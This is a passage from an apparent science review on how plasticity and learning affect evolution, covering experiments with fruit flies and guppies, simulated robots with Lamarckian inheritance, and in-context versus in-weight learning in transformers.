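More surprisingly, the flies selected to learn to avoid orange were poor at learning to avoid it. When Mery and Kawecki put quinine in the orange jelly, these flies showed no detectable change in the third period, the one that determined which eggs survived. They did respond to quinine in the pineapple jelly, a combination their ancestors had never encountered. If they did not use learning when it could affect which eggs survived, it is hard to see how learning could have sped up their evolution.

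Mery and Kawecki offer two possible answers. Learning may have been stronger in the early generations, when most of the genetic change took place. Alternatively, the flies that learned may have been too few to detect, and they may have been the ones with the strongest innate preference for pineapple.

Other explanations do not depend on which flies learn best. Females like to lay eggs where others have laid, so a rare fly with genes for preferring pineapple might still lay on orange if most others did. If learning led most flies to lay on pineapple, those genes would have more effect. Exposure to quinine might also have reduced the number or quality of a fly's later eggs, which would have added to the selection against orange, though Mery and Kawecki never saw such damage. They could not confirm any of these explanations, but their experiment shows that learning can either speed up or slow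 down evolution.

### Guppies moved away from their predators

In 2015, Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues reported in *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature* that in a new environment, unhelpful responses may be more important than helpful ones, such as learning to avoid a bitter fruit.

Trinidadian guppies are small fish that live in some streams with a predator, the pike cichlid, and in others without it. The researchers took guppies from a stream with cichlids and released 38 pregnant females and 38 males into each of two streams without cichlids. A year later, after three or four generations, they caught descendants from both streams, along with guppies from the source population and from a natural population that had long lived without cichlids.

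They bred all four groups in the laboratory for two generations, then split siblings between two kinds of tank. One kind received water from a tank where a cichlid ate two guppies a day, so the water carried the smell of the predator and of alarmed guppies. The other received water without these smells. As with the water fleas, researchers could measure plasticity by comparing relatives raised in different conditions, and genetic change by comparing populations raised in the same conditions.

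The traits were the activity levels of genes in the brains of adult males. Ghalambor and colleagues measured these from 37,493 *transcripts*, the RNA copies that cells make of genes. In 135 transcripts, activity had evolved in the same direction in both new populations and in the natural population without cichlids. When they shuffled the population labels at random, they typically found six such transcripts.

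They then compared this genetic change with the source population's plastic response to the absence of predators. Suppose a gene's activity in source fish is 100 with the smell of predators and 120 without it. If descendants in the new streams have an activity of 90 without the smell, plasticity raised the activity and evolution lowered it. Of the 135 transcripts, 120 (89%) showed such opposite changes. In the other 15, the plastic response was very small.

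Ghalambor and colleagues concluded that unhelpful plasticity had sped up evolution by moving traits further from the optimum, which strengthened selection. Plasticity also decreased in the new populations, most of all in the transcripts that had been most plastic. Ghalambor told Science News that organisms do not have to evolve when the environment's effect on them is already helpful.

Such rapid evolution can be dangerous, as the water flea figures show. Ghalambor and colleagues point out that these guppies may have avoided the worst of this because they had moved to a safer place. Food was scarcer there and competition greater, but the main cause of death was gone.

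### Chance, hormones and the guppy result

In 2018 two groups argued that the pattern could have arisen in other ways. In *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity*, Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer pointed to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

Both comparisons use the same measurement, the activity in source fish without the smell of predators, so an error in it can make plasticity and evolution appear to act in opposite directions. Suppose a gene's true activity is 100 in every fish and tank, but this measurement comes out at 110 by chance. Plasticity then appears to raise activity by 10, and evolution appears to lower it by 10. If the three measurements have independent random errors with equal variance, the two differences have a correlation of −0.5 even when true activity hasn't changed.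 Choosing only the genes that seem to have evolved makes the problem worse, because it favours those with large errors in the shared measurement. Mallard and colleagues reproduced the main patterns in simulated data without any selection.

Van Gestel and Weissing (2018), in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?*, objected to counting each gene as separate evidence, because one hormone can control many genes. Suppose that the level of a hormone is zero when guppies smell predators. Without the smell, it is 1.6 in source fish and, after a chance genetic change, 1.3 in their descendants. If a gene's activity rises by 10 for each unit of the hormone, it rises by 16 in the source fish but only 13 in the descendants, so the gene seems to have evolved downwards after a plastic increase. A gene that the hormone suppresses seems to have evolved upwards after a plastic decrease. A single change, perhaps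 due to the chance make-up of the founders, can therefore make hundreds of genes seem to evolve in the opposite direction to their plastic response.

Ghalambor and colleagues replied that neither alternative matched all their data. Chance should have produced many genes that evolved in opposite directions in the two streams, but they had found only one. Of the 400 combinations of settings that Mallard and colleagues had simulated, only 26 met all four criteria in the original analysis, and few of those resembled the guppy data. A single hormonal change should also have made the activity of the 135 transcripts rise and fall together, but few were strongly correlated, and many separate clusters showed the same pattern.

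The reply makes it unlikely that chance or one hormone produced the whole result, but the shared measurement could still exaggerate how often evolution opposed plasticity. Because the genes fall into related clusters, they also provide fewer than 135 independent tests. Ghalambor and colleagues never measured whether a change in gene activity helped a guppy survive or breed. They inferred that a plastic response was unhelpful when gene activity evolved in the opposite direction.

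That inference can fail when a helpful plastic response overshoots the new optimum. If a gene's activity starts at 100, the new optimum is 130 and plasticity raises activity to 150, the mismatch falls from 30 to 20, but evolution still has to lower the activity. *Genetic assimilation of ancestral plasticity during parallel adaptation to zinc contamination*, a study of the plant *Silene uniflora*, distinguishes this *overshooting* from *reversion*, in which the new optimum is closer to the original level than to the plastic one. It found that evolution generally reversed the plants' original plastic responses.

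### Other species and longer periods

Reversal is also common in other organisms. *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes* (Ho and Zhang, 2018) reanalysed gene activity in 44 cases of adaptation by bacteria, yeast and guppies. In 42 of them, genetic change reversed plastic changes more often than it reinforced them.

They also used a computer model of metabolism in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to predict the effects of switching its food from glucose to each of 50 other substances. On average, evolution reversed the plastic change in about 30% of chemical reactions and reinforced it in 1%. Most of the reversed reactions returned close to their original rates, so overshooting was rare. The model has no random measurement error, so regression to the mean cannot explain this result.

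Ho and Zhang propose that reversal is more common than reinforcement because a sudden change disrupts much of an organism's physiology. The organism survives in poor condition, and as it adapts, many traits return to roughly their old values. If plasticity moves a trait further than the distance between its old and new adapted values, genetic change has to move it back. For other traits, reversal and reinforcement should be equally likely. If half of the traits move too far, reversal should be three times as common as reinforcement. When Ho and Zhang excluded the traits that had moved too far, the excess of reversals in the real data disappeared.

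Studies of animals at high altitude also found that evolution mostly reverses plastic changes. *Evolutionary adaptations generally reverse phenotypic plasticity to restore ancestral phenotypes* found this by comparing lowland cattle at low and high altitude with Tibetan cattle. *Gene expression plasticity followed by genetic change during colonization* found the same in tree sparrows, but also concluded that plasticity had helped the birds survive when they first colonised high ground. A plastic response can therefore be useful at first even if evolution later undoes much of it. In fruit flies, *Advancing behavioural genomics by considering timescale* reports that 108 genes responded both to a brief change of diet and to long-term evolution on that diet, and over 90% of them changed in opposite directions in the two cases.

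The pattern is not universal. Across 34 transplant experiments with plants, the differences between locally adapted populations generally matched the direction of their ancestors' plasticity. Those experiments measured whole-plant traits rather than gene activity, which may partly explain the contrast. Time may also matter. *Plasticity, homeostasis, and evolution across timescales*, a later paper by the guppy researchers, reported that over longer periods evolution in similar streams tended to go in the same direction as plasticity. Unhelpful plastic responses may change first because selection against them is strongest.

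The predictability of the environment may also affect how much populations rely on plasticity and on genetic change. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (2025) describes an experiment that separated plastic from evolved responses to predictable and unpredictable temperatures.

Most of these comparisons show the direction of genetic change but not whether plasticity altered its speed. A reversal shows that the plastic response needed correcting, but not how quickly the correction happened. Measuring plasticity's effect on speed requires comparing similar populations with and without the plastic response, as in Mery and Kawecki's experiment.

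The experiments nevertheless show that plasticity doesn't always speed up or always slow down genetic change. The effect depends on how well the plastic response fits the new conditions. A response that brings every genotype close to the optimum weakens selection, while one that moves them further away strengthens it if the population survives. A response that fits only partly can speed up or slow down genetic change, depending on which genotypes it helps most, and both effects occurred in the fruit flies.

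## Simulated robots that inherit what their parents learned

Learning changed which genes spread among Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies, but no fly inherited its mother's memory of the bitter fruit. In most organisms, offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. A computer, however, can copy what one simulated robot has learned directly into its offspring, just as a language-model agent can leave notes for its successors. Researchers can therefore use these robots to test whether the *inheritance of acquired traits* helps a population cope with a changing environment.

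The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* may be an exception among animals. It learns to avoid a harmful bacterium after a day's exposure, and Coleen Murphy's group found the same avoidance in up to four later generations that had never been exposed to the bacterium (MacNeil, 2025, *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*). But Gainey, Shubin and Hunter could not consistently find it beyond the first generation of offspring (2025, *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*). A third laboratory has since confirmed it in the second generation. Differences in how the groups immobilised the worms during tests may explain part of the disagreement.

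### Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance

Each new robot in these experiments inherits a controller, the program that turns its inputs into movement, and improves it by trial and error. Under *Darwinian inheritance*, offspring receive the controller their parent started with, plus small random changes. Under *Lamarckian inheritance*, they receive the controller their parent had learned. In both cases, selection acts on performance after learning.

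Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, compared Lamarckian and Darwinian inheritance in an environment that did not change. Their simulated robots were built from blocks and hinges and had to steer through a series of target points. Both bodies and controllers evolved, and each new robot had 280 learning trials. After 30 generations, average fitness was about 25% higher with Lamarckian inheritance. The Lamarckian robots had reached the final Darwinian level in about half the time. They also performed better at birth, before any learning, because their inherited controllers suited their bodies.

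The variety of bodies shrank faster with Lamarckian inheritance, and Luo and colleagues warned that this could leave a population with too little variation to cope with a later change.

The benefit also depends on how long a robot has to learn. De Bruin, Glette and colleagues tested this with eight fixed bodies in *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026). Robots that started with controllers from earlier learning did better at first, but robots that learned from scratch caught up over many trials.

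### Conflicting results in changing environments

Early simulations suggested that Lamarckian inheritance is a disadvantage when the environment changes. *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance* (Sasaki and Tokoro, 1999) simulated individuals that had to learn to tell food from poison, and varied how much of this learning their offspring inherited. When the environment kept changing, the populations whose offspring inherited none of the learning adapted best.

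Paenke, Sendhoff and colleagues (2007), in *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments*, argued that inheriting learning helps a population adapt to present conditions but can leave it less prepared for the next change. Paenke (2008), in *Dynamics of Evolution and Learning*, describes the model in full. It has two environments, here called A and B, which favour opposite traits. An individual with the right trait has twice as many offspring as one with the wrong trait. Its genotype x, between 0 and 1, is its innate tendency to develop the trait that suits A, and learning improves its chance of developing whichever trait is right. At one of the learning strengths Paenke tested, that chance is

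1 − (1 − x)² in environment A, and 1 − x² in environment B

With x = 0.5, an individual has a 75% chance of developing the right trait in either environment. Under full Lamarckian inheritance, an offspring's x equals its parent's chance, after learning, of developing the trait for A. The table shows a population that starts at x = 0.5, spends three generations in A and then encounters B. Mutation is left out.

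| Generation | Environment | x with Lamarckian inheritance | Right trait, Lamarckian | Right trait, Darwinian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | A | 0.94 | 99.6% | 75% |
| 4 | B | 0.996 | 0.8% | 75% |

Three generations in A are enough to make the Lamarckian population almost useless in B. It doesn't overtake the Darwinian population until its ninth generation in B, so it benefits only if the environment stays the same for much longer than that.

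In Paenke's simulations, which included mutation, Lamarckian inheritance also did worse when the environment switched quickly and better when it switched slowly. When the degree of inheritance could itself evolve, most populations evolved a low degree if the environment switched every 10 generations or faster, and a high degree if it switched every 15 generations or slower. Populations that started with no Lamarckian inheritance evolved a high degree only when switches were at least 25 generations apart. At intermediate speeds, partial Lamarckian inheritance did worse than either none or full, so populations could not evolve gradually from one to the other.

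Paenke limits this conclusion to environments that switch back and forth. If conditions change quickly but do not reverse, inheriting what parents learned may still help. The steadily warming springs at Wytham would be an example, because what worked for a bird's parents is closer to the new optimum than what worked for its distant ancestors. In *An analysis of Lamarckian learning in changing environments*, Curran and O'Sullivan (2011) also proved that, under some conditions, Lamarckian inheritance can outperform learning that offspring do not inherit.

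Robot experiments gave the opposite result to the early simulations. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, switched the ground between flat and rugged two or five times in 30 generations. Lamarckian inheritance did better than Darwinian inheritance in every version. Its lead was largest, about 33%, when the ground started rugged and changed five times. Fitness dropped suddenly when the ground switched from flat to rugged, but the Lamarckian population recovered in the next generation. The Darwinian population kept losing fitness for another generation or two and struggled to recover.

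With five switches, each kind of ground lasted only five generations, so conditions changed fast enough for Lamarckian inheritance to do harm in Paenke's model. The speed of change therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In one task from the April 2026 study by de Bruin and colleagues, a robot had to catch a box that fell from a random position and carry it forward. Even with this variation, robots that started with their parent's learned controllers did better than those with Darwinian inheritance.

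### Conflict and predictability

A month later, *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) proposed that the outcome depends on whether the change is conflicting and whether it is predictable. A change is conflicting if it requires behaviour opposed to what worked before, and predictable if the robot has information about which behaviour it now needs.

De Bruin and colleagues tested this with soft robots in a two-dimensional simulator. Each body consisted of 5 to 25 squares on a grid. Some squares were rigid, some were soft, and some could stretch and shrink, which let the robot move. Every square contained a copy of the same small neural network, with 321 parameters, so an offspring could use its parent's controller even if its body had a different shape. Each generation had 100 robots, and their 100 offspring replaced all of them. The robots that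 travelled furthest in the required direction were the most likely to reproduce. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, for 100 generations each time.

Every robot had 50 learning trials, and its best trial determined its fitness. The researchers used two learning methods in case the result depended on how robots learned:

- *Bayesian optimisation* builds a statistical model of which parameters are likely to work and uses it to choose what to try next. It explores widely. With Lamarckian inheritance, a robot began by trying its parent's eight best sets of parameters.
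- *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the controller during each trial according to how well the robot is moving. It is better at refining a controller that already works. With Lamarckian inheritance, a robot began with the parameters from the start of its parent's best trial.

In the first experiment, robots crossed rugged ground that changed by a set percentage between generations. They had no warning of the changes, but a way of walking that worked on one rough surface also tended to work on another. Lamarckian inheritance did better at every rate of change, though its advantage was greatest when the ground stayed the same.

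In the second experiment, the ground was flat and the required direction switched between left and right every generation. A robot could tell which way to go only from its results in each trial. Darwinian inheritance now did better than Lamarckian inheritance with both learning methods. Combining Lamarckian inheritance with reinforcement learning gave the worst results, probably because reinforcement learning kept refining a controller that moved the robot the wrong way. Bayesian optimisation explored more and could recover from a bad start more easily.

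The third experiment was the same except that each controller had one extra input, a sensor showing the required direction. Lamarckian inheritance was again better, and its combination with reinforcement learning went from the worst result to the best. The sensor did not help robots with Darwinian inheritance.

| | Robot can tell what it needs to do | Robot cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Old behaviour still works** | Lamarckian better (unchanging rugged ground) | Lamarckian better (changing rugged ground) |
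| **Opposite behaviour needed** | Lamarckian better (direction switches, with sensor) | Darwinian better (direction switches, no sensor) |

This classification explains much of the earlier disagreement. Flat and rugged ground probably require similar ways of moving, so Luo and colleagues' robots could reuse what their parents had learned. They also received continuous information about the direction of their target. The robots that caught boxes could sense the distance to the nearest object, which may explain why they too benefited from inherited learning. In Paenke's model, by contrast, the two environments favour opposite traits, and an individual can inherit a tendency towards one trait but not a rule for choosing between them.

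But the classification leaves out how long each environment lasts. Paenke found that Lamarckian inheritance helps even with opposite environments if they switch slowly enough. De Bruin and colleagues switched the direction every generation, which is the worst timing for inheriting from a parent, because the parent's direction was always wrong for its offspring. If the direction had been random, a parent's controller would have suited its offspring about half the time. The finding that Darwinian inheritance is better when changes are conflicting and unpredictable may therefore hold only when they are also fast.

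### Why the sensor changes the result

The sensor lets a robot inherit a response to the environment. Suppose that a robot's velocity follows the reaction norm from earlier, z = a + b·E, where E is +1 if the robot should go right and −1 if it should go left, and that the ideal velocity equals E. A robot with a = 1 and b = 0 always goes right, while one with a = 0 and b = 1 goes whichever way the sensor indicates.

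These controllers work equally well for a robot that only needs to go right, because both give a velocity of +1, so suppose that learning corrects an error by changing a and b by equal amounts. The first robot starts with a = 0 and b = 0, has to go right, and ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Its offspring inherits these values but has to go left. Its starting velocity is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it has to learn to go one unit faster to the left, which it does by lowering a to 0 and raising b to 1. Its own offspring then goes in the correct direction from birth, as do all later generations.

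Without a sensor, only the parameter *a* can change. The first robot learns *a* = 1, its offspring has to change that to −1, and the next has to change it back to 1. The table shows how fast each newborn robot moves in the required direction before it learns anything. A negative number means it moves the wrong way.

| Generation | Required direction | Lamarckian, no sensor | Lamarckian, with sensor | Darwinian, with or without sensor |
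|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Left | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The real controllers were far more complicated, but their performance before learning followed a similar pattern. De Bruin and colleagues found that the performance of Darwinian controllers stayed close to zero throughout. Lamarckian controllers without a sensor did badly, especially with reinforcement learning. Those with a sensor also did badly at first, but worked well in both directions after a few generations.

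This also explains why the sensor did not help under Darwinian inheritance. The required direction never changes during a robot's life, so the sensor gives it the same reading throughout. Only a lineage whose members pass on what they learned in both directions can learn which direction goes with each reading. The offspring then inherit a reaction norm with the right slope, which is plasticity their ancestors acquired through learning.

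In principle, ordinary mutation and selection can produce the same response. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (2019), Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues simulated populations whose members each experienced only one environment. When the environment changed every generation, the populations evolved the ideal slope even though plasticity carried a fitness penalty. The robots with Darwinian inheritance had only 100 generations, which may have been too few.

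Rago and colleagues also found that when each environment lasted about 4,000 generations, plasticity first increased and then fell to zero, much as plasticity with a fitness penalty declined after a shift in Scheiner and colleagues' simulations. Plasticity survived such slow change only if mutations were so small that the population could not finish adapting before the next switch. A robot lineage that learned quickly and went right for many generations might likewise lose its ability to go left, if responding to the sensor carried a fitness penalty. De Bruin and colleagues did not test this, since the direction in their simulations changed every generation.

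### What the robots leave untested

The May 2026 study used simple tasks in a single simulator. Every robot had to travel as far as possible in one dimension, and the conflicting environments differed only in direction. De Bruin and colleagues suggest testing changes that require different bodies, which a better controller might not make up for. The robots' sensor was also always correct. Ashander and colleagues' simulations showed that a strong response to an unreliable cue can be worse than no response. A robot that inherited a tendency to always follow its sensor would go the wrong way whenever the reading was wrong.

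Results from a simulator may also change in the physical world. In 2024, Luo and colleagues built some of their best robots and found that performance fell from simulation to reality by about 35% with Lamarckian inheritance and 47% with Darwinian inheritance. They tested only four robots.

These experiments leave out extinction, which is their most important omission for studying survival. De Bruin and colleagues kept the population at 100 however badly the robots performed, so even a generation in which every robot went the wrong way left 100 offspring. Paenke's populations also stayed at 100. The experiments compare average performance, but a population can do well on average and still die out in one bad period.

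This could happen in Paenke's two environments if population size were free to change. If an individual with the right trait left 1.4 offspring and one with the wrong trait left 0.7, the Darwinian population in the earlier example would grow by about 22% every generation in either environment. The Lamarckian population would grow by almost 40% in its third generation in A, then shrink for seven generations after the switch to B and lose more than four-fifths of its members. A large population could survive that decline and start growing again, but a small one might not.

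## Transformers that learn from the prompt or in their weights

The robots that inherited learned controllers and had a direction sensor eventually went the right way from birth, because their lineage had learned how to respond to the sensor. Training can do something similar for a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It can store in the weights either an answer or a procedure for working out the answer from examples in the prompt.

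*In-context learning* is adapting to information in the prompt without changing the weights. For example, if a prompt pairs the invented words "blick", "dax" and "wug" with the numbers 7, 2 and 9 and then asks for the number of "dax", the answer can only come from the prompt. *In-weight learning* changes the weights, normally during training. A transformer relies on this kind of learning when a prompt simply asks for the capital of Spain.

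In *Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (2025), Ku, Griffiths and Chan likened in-context learning to plasticity and in-weight learning to genetic evolution. They revised the paper in 2026 as *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*. The analogy covers only what each kind of learning achieves, because training works differently from evolution. An algorithm directly adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the model's errors, with no population and no selection among variants.

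Evolutionary theory predicts that stable environments favour genetic change and changing environments favour plasticity if there are reliable cues. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same is true of transformers.

### Varying stability and reliability separately

Small, four-layer transformers were trained for 50,000 steps on one of two tasks. In the first, the prompt gave points on a sine curve, and the model had to predict the curve's height at another position. In the second, the prompt showed handwritten characters, each with one of two labels, and the model had to label another character. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets.

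Cue reliability was how well the examples in a prompt identified the right answer. For the sine curves, Ku and colleagues lowered it by adding noise to the points. For the characters, it ranged from 0.5, where the labels in the prompt were no better than chance, to 1, where they were always right. Environmental stability was how much the correct curve or labels stayed the same from one training prompt to the next, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (no change). For each task, the researchers trained models on 132 combinations of stability and reliability, three times each.

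In a stable task, the prompt and the weights lead to the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which one a model relies on. The researchers therefore tested the models on prompts that conflicted with the training environment. They measured how far each prediction was from the prompt's answer and from the answer that was correct in training, then combined the two errors into a preference score. A score of 1 means that the model relies only on the prompt, and 0 means that it relies only on its weights.

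Suppose the curve from training has a height of 1 at some position, and the curve in the prompt has a height of −1 there. A model that predicts −0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 against the prompt's curve and 2.56 against the curve from training. If the score is the second error divided by the sum of both errors, it is 0.94, so the model relies almost entirely on the prompt.

Ku and colleagues found that, as evolutionary theory predicts, models relied heavily on the prompt when the task kept changing and the cues were reliable, and more on their weights as the task became more stable. This shift was often abrupt at the point where the task stopped changing.

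The abruptness makes sense if stability is the correlation between the tasks at successive training steps. Even at a stability of 0.999, the correlation falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps and to practically zero after 50,000, so an answer fixed in the weights goes out of date many times during training. It stays correct throughout only if stability is exactly 1.

### Shifts in both directions

The models' relative reliance on the prompt and their weights also changed during training. On the character task, in a very stable environment, they relied on the prompt at first and gradually shifted to their weights. Ku and colleagues liken this to genetic assimilation, which Waddington thought he had seen in fruit flies. On the sine-curve task, the models relied on their weights at first and only later came to rely much more on the prompt.

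Ku and colleagues explain both shifts by saying that a model first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn, then moves to the one that suits the environment better in the long run. A transformer can easily learn to find a matching character in the prompt and copy its label, but it takes a long time to memorise 1,623 labels. For sine curves the difficulty is reversed, because a network can quickly learn a single curve but needs a complicated procedure to fit a new one from a few points.

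To measure how hard each strategy was to learn, the researchers trained models in environments where only that strategy worked and added up the errors over all of training. A strategy learned quickly produces a small total. The total was smaller for in-context learning on characters and for in-weight learning on sine curves. In both tasks, models first adopted the strategy with the smaller total.

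They then made the labels easier to memorise by cutting the number of characters to 100. If characters appear at random, it takes about 12,900 draws on average to see all 1,623, but only about 520 to see all 100. With the smaller set, the preference score started below 0.2 and rose later, so the models relied first on their weights and later on the prompt. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers changed how hard the labels were to memorise and the order reversed. The new order also differs from Lande's model of a sudden environmental shift, where plasticity comes first.

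### Why in-context learning can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) had already reported the shift from prompt to weights. In-context learning appeared and then faded when training went on long enough, even in a task that it could solve completely. Earlier experiments did not show this because they stopped at 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked.

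*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the pattern by how often each item appears. In its theory, a model has one predictor that memorises and another that copies labels from the prompt, and for each input it uses whichever has the lower expected error. The memorising predictor improves on an item each time it appears. The copying predictor's error cannot fall below a certain level if the prompt contains irrelevant labels, because it cannot ignore them completely.

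Their formulas show when memorising can become better than copying. In a task with two possible labels and eight examples in the prompt, one of them irrelevant, the copying predictor's error cannot fall below about 0.020 on the usual logarithmic scale with typical settings. The memorising predictor's error is 0.29 after it has seen an item once, 0.047 after ten times and 0.019 after 25, when it becomes the better choice. In-context learning therefore works better for rare items and in-weight learning for common ones. As training continues, even rare items appear often enough to memorise. The theory does not explain why in-context learning fades when both predictors could do equally well.

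The strategy that replaces in-context learning may still depend on the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label a character after seeing two labelled examples. When they swapped the two labels in a test, the model followed the prompt early in training, but later it gave the label it had memorised. It could do this only if the memorised label appeared somewhere in the prompt; otherwise, its accuracy was barely above chance. In biological terms, this would be incomplete assimilation, because the response is partly fixed but still needs part of its cue.

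The two strategies also shared parts of the network. The second layer hardly changed during the shift, while parts of the first layer took on a different function. In-context learning could not develop quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same image as the query.

Plasticity that carries a fitness penalty tends to disappear in a stable environment, as it did in simulations by Rago and colleagues and by Scheiner and colleagues. It is unclear whether in-context learning carries a similar penalty. In one set of Ku and colleagues' runs with characters, models still relied on the prompt at a stability of 0.999, but in-context learning remained useful because the correct labels could still change. When a task never changed, models shifted to relying on their weights. This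 shift need not reflect a penalty for maintaining in-context learning, since memorised answers are also more accurate when the cues are imperfect.

The models that kept relying on the prompt might also have stopped doing so with longer training. Ku and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, while in the 2023 study in-context learning faded only after more than ten times as many. The two setups differ, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Singh and colleagues found that the two strategies share components, which suggests a possible trade-off, since a part of the first layer that serves one strategy may be less useful for the other.

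### Tasks outside the trained range

Ku and colleagues changed the task often but always drew it from the same family. A plastic response can fail when conditions leave the range in which it evolved, as happened to the highland ragwort at the bottom of Mount Etna. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether in-context learning has a similar limit.

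Each of their tasks was a set of ten coefficients, w. An example in the prompt consisted of ten random numbers, x, and their weighted sum:

y = w·x

The prompt gave the model 50 such examples, and the model had to predict y for a new x. Ten examples without noise are enough to calculate all ten coefficients exactly, so any failure had to come from the model's response to the cue and not from the cue itself.

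Each task's ten coefficients formed a vector of the same length, so tasks differed only in direction, and the angle between two vectors measured how different the tasks were. At 180°, every coefficient has the opposite sign. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, each on tasks within a set angle of one central direction. This angle ranged from 15° to 180°, and at 180° the training range covered every possible task. They then tested each model on tasks at all angles.

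Models trained only on angles below about 120° did well on new tasks within their training range but badly outside it. Models whose training range extended beyond about 120° did equally well on every task, even those far from any in training. The table compares these models with one that always answers as if the new task were the closest one in its training range. The new task is 175° from the central direction, and the largest possible error is 4.

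| Angle covered by training | Share of all tasks covered | Error when using the closest training task | Error of the trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.3 | High |
| 90° | 50% | 1.8 | Lower, but still substantial |
| 120° | 94% | 0.9 | Falls to a low level around here |
| 135° | 99% | 0.5 | Low |

Training on half of all possible tasks was not enough, and the training range at the threshold left out only about 6% of them, so the models went beyond their training less than the angle suggests. But coverage alone does not explain the threshold. When tasks had only three coefficients, 120° covered 75% of them, and the threshold was still about the same. It was also the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers. Adding noise to the examples raised the threshold to about 135°.

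On familiar tasks with only a few examples in the prompt, the narrowly trained models predicted better than ordinary least squares, the standard method for estimating such coefficients, because training had already narrowed down the likely answers. The broadly trained models performed about as well as least squares. Training on a broad range of tasks can therefore reduce accuracy on familiar ones, even if maintaining in-context learning does not.

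The number of training tasks mattered as well as their range. Goddard and colleagues varied the number from 4 to 2,048 in a further 480 models. When a few tasks were spread over a wide range, the models memorised them and failed on new tasks even within that range. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that models in several other settings also moved from memorising to generalising as tasks became more diverse. However, Azizian and Hasan (2025) found in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that more variety is not always better: training data with many rare, extreme cases helps a model identify the right task after conditions change, but makes it generalise worse when it has few examples.

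Even the broadly trained models had been trained on only one kind of rule, a weighted sum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained transformers on one kind of mathematical function and tested them on others. Given enough examples, each model did about as well as a function of the familiar kind fitted to the new data. Fitting a straight line to points from the curve y = x² shows why this fails. For x values of −1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at a height of two-thirds. More points from the same curve don't make the line bend, so the response is limited even when the cue is perfect.

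A model may still manage an unfamiliar task by combining familiar ones. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) start from the theory that in-context learning identifies which training task the examples in the prompt belong to. A model cannot identify a task that was absent from training, but it can carry one out step by step if each step is familiar. Errors accumulate, so if each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. Tong and colleagues assume that the model already has a suitable plan and do not address how it would find one.

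A prompt can be unfamiliar in its task or in its wording. Someone who writes "revert" to mean "reply", as is common in Indian English, may confuse a model that has mostly seen the word in programming, where it means "undo". Enough examples can make the intended task clear if their wording is consistent, but if each one introduces a different unfamiliar term, it can add as much confusion as evidence.

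### From small models to large ones

In-context learning can also fade in language models, not just in small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that language models called MultiBERTs could use context to work out the grammatical role of random tokens (the units of text a model processes) early in training, but had lost this ability by the end. The same happened in Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano 1, training the finished model further until it memorised certain facts, its in-context learning weakened.

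*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia models of many sizes at different points in training and found that in-context learning generally improved, so the earlier results do not mean that large models gradually stop learning from prompts. The models could continue patterns made of random tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare. Chan and colleagues' theory suggests that the ability lasts because ordinary text keeps introducing new names, facts and documents that appear too rarely to memorise but make sense in context. Much of a language model's training environment is therefore volatile but has fairly reliable cues.

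Larger models are also limited in what they can learn from the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, examples of an artificial rule that sorted items into ten classes. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. The model did much better when the answer had already appeared in the prompt and it only had to find it.

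De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four language models on nine tasks, such as checking a path through a maze, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. Accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, but fell as the test cases became less like those examples. Goddard and colleagues' threshold is a different limit because it depends on distance from the training tasks. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and might cope better.

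Models also struggled with realistic material. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on new information in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model tested without the new information solved less than 1%, so the information did help. Many failures occurred because the models ignored it. Some of the information contradicted what the models had learned in training, which makes those tasks a natural version of Ku and colleagues' conflict test.

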